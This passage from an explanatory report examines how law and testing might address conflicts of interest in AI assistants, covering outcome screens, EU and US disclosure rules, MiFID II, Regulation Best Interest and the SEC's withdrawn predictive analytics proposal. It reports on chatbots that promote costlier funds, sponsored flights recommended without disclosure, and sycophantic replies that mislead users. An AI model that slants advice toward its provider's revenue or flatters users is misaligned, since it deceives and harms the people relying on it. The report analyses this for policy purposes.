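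In the fund experiment, the screen would need the amount the customer planned to invest. Which provider is worse depends on that amount, so a firm couldn't simply remove one of them from its list. The screen would also need every relevant cost, and Greubel and colleagues note that a fund's published expense ratio can leave out brokerage fees, platform charges and differences in tax. With the full figures, software could compare the funds using simple arithmetic and block a dominated recommendation before the customer sees it.

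The screen suits products that differ mainly in cost, such as funds that track the same index. It would also catch the sponsored flight in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Because it checks the result, it works whether the bias came from a prompt, an advertisement, training or the selection of versions, and it would catch honest mistakes too.

A screen can't help when each option has some advantage. Most of the advertised drugs in the *Lancet Digital Health* study were acceptable treatments, so a screen would not have flagged those recommendations. A seller could also add a small feature to an expensive product and argue that it was no longer equivalent to the cheaper one. And the better alternative may be a combination, such as the term insurance plus savings account that Indian agents seldom recommended. A screen that compared one policy with another would not have found it.

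The word "available" leaves another gap. If a bank's assistant considers only the bank's own funds, its recommendation can pass the screen even though a competitor sells the same exposure for less. Greubel and colleagues want firms to keep records of their recommendations and the alternatives they considered, which would at least let a reviewer see how narrow the choice was.

They also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could trigger a review. Investors whose chatbot had no disclosed interest rated its advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The gap is statistically significant, but if a firm's chatbot always promoted the worse fund, the firm would see a steady 3.75 and have no higher rating to compare it with. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to the flattering replies that misled them, so for sycophancy,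 low satisfaction could lead reviewers to investigate the better advice.

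## Where the law requires disclosure and where it forbids the conflict

Assessors usually need a company's permission to see its system prompts or rejected versions, but legislators can require the company to tell users about a conflict of interest. They can also forbid the conflict and require the company to show that it has complied. So far, laws written for AI systems mostly require disclosure. Limits on the conflicts themselves come mainly from rules for finance and for very large platforms.

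| Rule | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Requires a notice that the user is dealing with AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Requires labels on ads and the main criteria behind recommendations | In force |
| California SB 243 | Requires a notice that a companion chatbot is not human | In force since January 2026 |
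| EU MiFID II, Article 24(10) | Forbids staff incentives to recommend a less suitable investment | In force |
| US Regulation Best Interest | Requires brokers to put retail customers' interests first | In force |
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Forbids gatekeepers to favour their own products in rankings | In force |
| US proposal on predictive data analytics | Would have made firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts | Withdrawn in June 2025 |
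| US Youth AI Privacy Act | Would ban chatbot advertising to minors | Introduced in 2026 |

### What companies have to tell users

Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told, by their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. As Greubel and colleagues point out, this notice doesn't reveal whose interests the system serves. A bank could comply with Article 50 and still have its chatbot promote its most expensive fund to everyone. The Act also bans some manipulative AI, but only when demanding conditions on impaired decisions and significant harm are met. Its list of high-risk uses, which carry stricter duties, doesn't expressly include personalised investment advice.

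American states have passed similar notice rules for companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that a notice that the chatbot is not human made no detectable difference. Such a notice can stop people from mistaking a program for a person, but it doesn't change the company's interest in keeping them talking.

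An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have required operators to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages heavy use, but the final law left this out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Newsom thought such broad restrictions might end up banning minors from using these products at all. In New York, S9051B, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, would prohibit companion chatbots from using features considered unsafe for minors.

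Advertising rules require more relevant disclosures. Under Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, an online platform must mark each ad as an ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give the main reasons the user is seeing it. EU consumer law also forbids traders to present search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. A booking assistant that finds flights might well fall under that rule, in which case many of the assistants Wu and colleagues tested would have broken it by not disclosing the sponsorship. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat an ad disguised as independent content as deceptive. These rules require disclosure of payment, but they don't limit how strongly an assistant may promote the sponsored product.

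Article 27 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a description of the objective. Platforms that recommend content must explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most and why. The largest platforms must also offer users a version that doesn't rely on profiling them. However, the Act defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, and a chatbot that writes a private answer doesn't obviously fit. Even where the rule applies, few people read terms and conditions.

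### Limits on the conflict itself

Financial law already forbids some conflicts, even if the client knows about them. Under Article 24(10) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm may not use pay or sales targets to encourage staff to recommend one product when another would better meet the client's needs.

This rule is about staff, but a firm that replaced its advisers with a chatbot could create the same preference through the system prompt instead of a bonus. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI system to favour a product. If the chatbot is giving investment advice in the legal sense, the firm's other duties already apply, including those to act in the client's best interests and to consider whether an equivalent product would do. Recommending a particular fund based on the client's circumstances generally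 counts as investment advice, but recommending only a provider may not.

Regulation Best Interest, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, covers brokers' recommendations to retail customers. Disclosure alone does not satisfy it, because brokers must also consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. According to the SEC, recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in the customer's best interest. The worse fund in Greubel and colleagues' experiment was the more expensive of two such products.

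The regulation treats a firm's own conflicts more leniently than those of its employees. The firm must reduce conflicts that give individual brokers a reason to put their own interests ahead of the customer's, and it must eliminate sales contests and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period. Disclosure can be enough for many of the firm's own conflicts, provided the recommendation is still in the customer's best interest. A chatbot is not an employee, so a bias in its instructions would seem to count as the firm's own conflict. A firm that automates its advice could therefore face a weaker rule on conflicts, even though the same bias would then reach every customer.

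The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts companies from favouring their own products, a conflict that bans on commissions don't cover. It applies to gatekeepers, the very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. Article 6(5) forbids them to rank their own products above similar ones from other companies, so an app store couldn't favour its owner's music service in its rankings. The Act lists virtual assistants among its services, but the ban applies to a company's assistant only if the Commission has designated the company for that service. The ban also doesn't cover sponsors' products, so an assistant could comply and still favour whichever airline paid most.

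Some American legislators would remove the advertising conflict entirely for children. Ji and colleagues report that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven major AI companies about their advertising safeguards in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. Such a ban is easier to enforce than a rule about slanted answers, because an inspector can see whether an ad appears. But it wouldn't stop a company from making its chatbot flattering enough that children keep coming back.

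### The SEC's test

The most ambitious attempt to make firms eliminate conflicts was the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a proposed rule for brokers and investment advisers. It covered any technology that predicts or guides investment behaviour, from a chatbot to the software that decides when a trading app sends a notification. Regulation Best Interest, by contrast, applies only when a broker makes a recommendation, so an app that merely nudges customers to trade more can fall outside it.

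A firm would have had to take three steps:

1. Look for conflicts in every current or reasonably foreseeable use of the technology with investors. This included testing it before launch, before any material change and periodically afterwards.
2. Determine whether each conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests.
3. If it did, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

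The first two steps set different thresholds. A conflict existed if the technology took the firm's interest into account at all, which in the flight formula means any λ above zero. But the firm had to remove or neutralise the conflict only if the technology put that interest ahead of the investor's. If the same rule applied to a travel assistant, the provider would have a conflict to record at λ = 0.3, but the assistant would still recommend flight A, so the provider might not have to change anything. At λ = 0.8, the assistant would recommend flight B, and the provider would have to remove or neutralise the conflict. The SEC set no numerical weights, and the result would have depended on the facts of each case. Still, its test was closer to judging advice by its results than to Lange's view that deciding on a conflicted basis is wrong in itself.

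The SEC's own examples work the same way. An adviser's financial model might include the fee the adviser would earn from an investment. This would be a conflict, but a harmless one if investors did equally well with or without that figure in the model. A model that rejected good investments because they earned the adviser too little would fail the test. A firm would also have to deal with an unintended conflict, such as software that favoured the firm because it had current prices for the firm's own funds and outdated, higher prices for its rivals' funds.

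An automated investment service that steered clients to its own funds could eliminate the conflict by deleting the data that identified those funds, but not by replacing it with a substitute that had the same effect. By that standard, the booking site that replaced commissions with a "reliability" score would still have a conflict.

To neutralise a conflict, the firm could leave its own interest in the calculation and add a counterweight, such as giving more weight to the investor's costs. This is harder than it sounds. If a provider multiplies the user's value by w, the score becomes wu + λr, which ranks the options in the same order as

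u + (λ/w)r

The counterweight therefore reduces the effect of λ without removing it. With λ at 0.8, a commission of 5 adds 4 to a flight's score. Flight A (u = 10, no commission) overtakes flight B (u = 7) once w exceeds 4/3. But flight C, with u = 9 and the same commission as B, stays ahead of A until w exceeds 4. A provider that chose its counterweight by checking flights like B would still give bad advice on flights like C. Deleting the commission from the score avoids the problem.

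Firms using language models would have found the proposal hardest to follow. The SEC recognised that a firm might not know what a model trained on the entire internet had learned, or whether any of it favoured the firm. It suggested building in features that explain the model's outputs, limiting who could use the model and for what, or assuming that a suspected conflict was real and neutralising it. A firm that still couldn't meet the requirements would have had to stop using the model with investors, even if it had licensed the model from another company and couldn't see the code. The drug-advertisement study suggests that explanations would have been a weak safeguard. The SEC also suggested comparing the outputs with and without the firm's interest, which was sounder and is essentially the paired test.

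### Why the SEC did not rely on disclosure

The SEC argued that a conflict in software can spread to a firm's customers faster than the firm can tell them about it. An accurate disclosure might also have to be long and technical, and might have to change as the software learned about each investor. The SEC also said disclosure may not help when the problem is human psychology rather than a lack of information.

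The fund experiment supports the last of these reasons better than the others. Its notice about the bank's bonus was short and plain, so length and jargon can't explain why it had so little effect, though it omitted which fund earned the bonus.

The SEC also preferred elimination because software is easier to test and correct than a person. A firm can rerun a program thousands of times with the conflict of interest removed, which it can't do with a conversation between a client and a broker who earns commissions.

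In 2022, Charles Schwab settled SEC allegations about an automated investment service that it marketed as having no advisory fee. According to the SEC, Schwab didn't tell clients that the service kept a preset share of their money in cash because this guaranteed revenue for an affiliate. The case was about that failure to disclose. Under the proposed rule, Schwab would also have had to determine whether the cash holdings put its interest ahead of its clients' and, if so, fix the problem even if it had clearly disclosed the holdings.

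### Objections and withdrawal

The SEC received nearly 100 written submissions on the proposal, mostly from institutions and industry groups that strongly opposed it, according to *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors* by SIFMA, which represents American securities firms. SIFMA (2023) called the requirements "unreasonable and unworkable". Markets Media's *SEC Urged to Withdraw Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* summarises SIFMA's objections, including that the rule would cover every type of interaction with investors and burden many uses of technology unrelated to the SEC's stated concerns. The Financial Technology Association's *FTA Raises Major Concerns with SEC’s Overly Broad Predictive Data Analytics Rule* added that the rule duplicated existing ones and would limit ordinary investors' access to low-cost services.

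The complaint about breadth was justified. The SEC's definition included simple financial models in spreadsheets, though the agency expected those to need only a simple review. Opponents also argued that almost anything that made an app easier to use might count as serving the firm's interest, because brokers earn more when customers trade more. Firms had to fix only the conflicts that put their own interest first, but they would still have had to look for conflicts in every covered tool, test each tool and document the results. Even firms with harmless software would therefore have faced costs.

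A narrower rule could have met much of this objection. The SEC asked for comments on limiting the requirement to investment advice and recommendations, and on allowing disclosure for technologies that ordinary people could easily understand. A rule limited to advice and recommendations would still have covered a chatbot that recommended a fund, but not notifications that encourage frequent trading, which were a large part of the SEC's reason for acting.

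Some opponents also argued that the SEC lacked the authority to adopt the rule. The SEC relied on a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act that lets it prohibit or restrict certain conflicts of interest. These opponents read the provision as a limited power to support standards for investment advice. In June 2024, a federal appeals court struck down a different SEC rule on private funds, holding that the provision for investment advisers concerned retail customers. That ruling threatened the technology proposal's coverage of private funds more than its protections for retail customers.

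No court decided the question for this proposal. The SEC, by then under new leadership, withdrew it as of 17 June 2025, together with 13 other proposals (SEC, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). The SEC does not intend to issue a final version and would have to publish a new proposal if it changed its mind. The withdrawal notice contains no assessment of the test or the objections to it. No firm ever had to comply, so there is no evidence on whether firms could have carried out the test or what it would have cost them.

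### A duty of loyalty

Most people who ask an AI system for advice aren't dealing with a broker or investment adviser, so financial law doesn't protect them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a broader protection in 2016. He argued that online companies that collect sensitive information about people who depend on them should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. The companies could still make money from advertising, but they couldn't invite people's trust and then use what they had learned against them. The extent of the duty would depend on the trust a company invites, so a company that offers a general-purpose AI assistant would owe its users more loyalty than a shop that offers an AI assistant to its customers.

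Anthony Aguirre and three colleagues applied the idea to AI systems in a 2020 paper on "AI loyalty". Under their definition, which uses both remedies, a system is loyal to the extent that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes any remaining conflicts transparent and gives priority to the user's interests. They wanted developers to consider loyalty during design, along with values such as privacy and fairness, and discussed ways to encourage it, from market pressure to strict regulation.

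The best-known criticism of Balkin's proposal came in 2019 from Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users if the company makes its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers. A doctor has some conflicts with her patients, but she doesn't earn most of her income by selling access to them. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make such companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as restricting their business models or breaking them up.

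Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money. A statute that created duties to users would limit the pursuit of profit, as safety and pollution laws do. This seems to answer the legal objection but not the economic one. A company that still earns more from disloyal answers has a reason to do only what the duty requires, and courts would have to notice when it did less. The higher returns on annuities in states with a fiduciary duty suggest that liability can work despite such incentives. But a court can examine an annuity's price and return, while a slightly slanted answer in a private conversation leaves much less evidence.

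The clash with shareholders may also be weaker at some AI companies. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects, who can include users. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so the law permits directors to be loyal to users but gives users no way to compel it.

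### The case for disclosure as law

The experiments give little reason to expect that users will correct for a conflict once they know about it. Legislators may still have good reasons to require disclosure. One reason is that a company can label its ads cheaply. Under the SEC's proposal, a company would have had to test and document each technology, which is easier for a large bank than for a small adviser. If few of its tools are biased, most of the money it spends on testing and documentation would not protect anyone.

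Regulators also need to know less to require disclosure. A legislature only has to define a payment to require a label, but if it wants to forbid biased advice, it has to decide what good advice would have been, or at least how to recognize it. The SEC's difficulty in defining the technologies it wanted to cover suggests how hard this can be.

Another argument is that disclosure preserves choice. Some people would accept slightly biased recommendations in return for a free assistant, and a ban would take that option away. In 2021 comments to the SEC, the trading app Robinhood argued that investors can navigate conflicts that firms adequately disclose. The argument is persuasive when users have alternatives and can judge how much the bias harms them. It is much weaker for a child, or for someone in financial distress whose assistant keeps suggesting payday loans.

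In the United States, disclosure requirements are also more likely to survive a court challenge than bans on the conflict. The First Amendment protects much commercial speech, and judges have generally been more willing to let the government require a short factual statement than restrict what a company communicates. A company could argue that a rule about its assistant's recommendations restricts its speech. Balkin's proposal was partly an answer to this problem, since the law already regulates what doctors and lawyers tell their clients.

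Disclosure can shame a company into giving up a conflict, as it did many advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments. This only works if some companies would be embarrassed to make the disclosure and others could avoid making it. The notice under Article 50 can't have that effect, because every chatbot provider has to give the same one. Having to state that its assistant recommends airlines that pay commission might shame a company into stopping, if a rival could truthfully advertise that its own assistant doesn't do this.

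Disclosure can also shame a company even if ordinary users never read it. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a public archive of their ads, including who paid for each one and the main criteria used to target it. A journalist or a competitor can search the archive for patterns that no single user would see. But the archive covers only ads, so a company that slants its AI's answers doesn't have to report that there.
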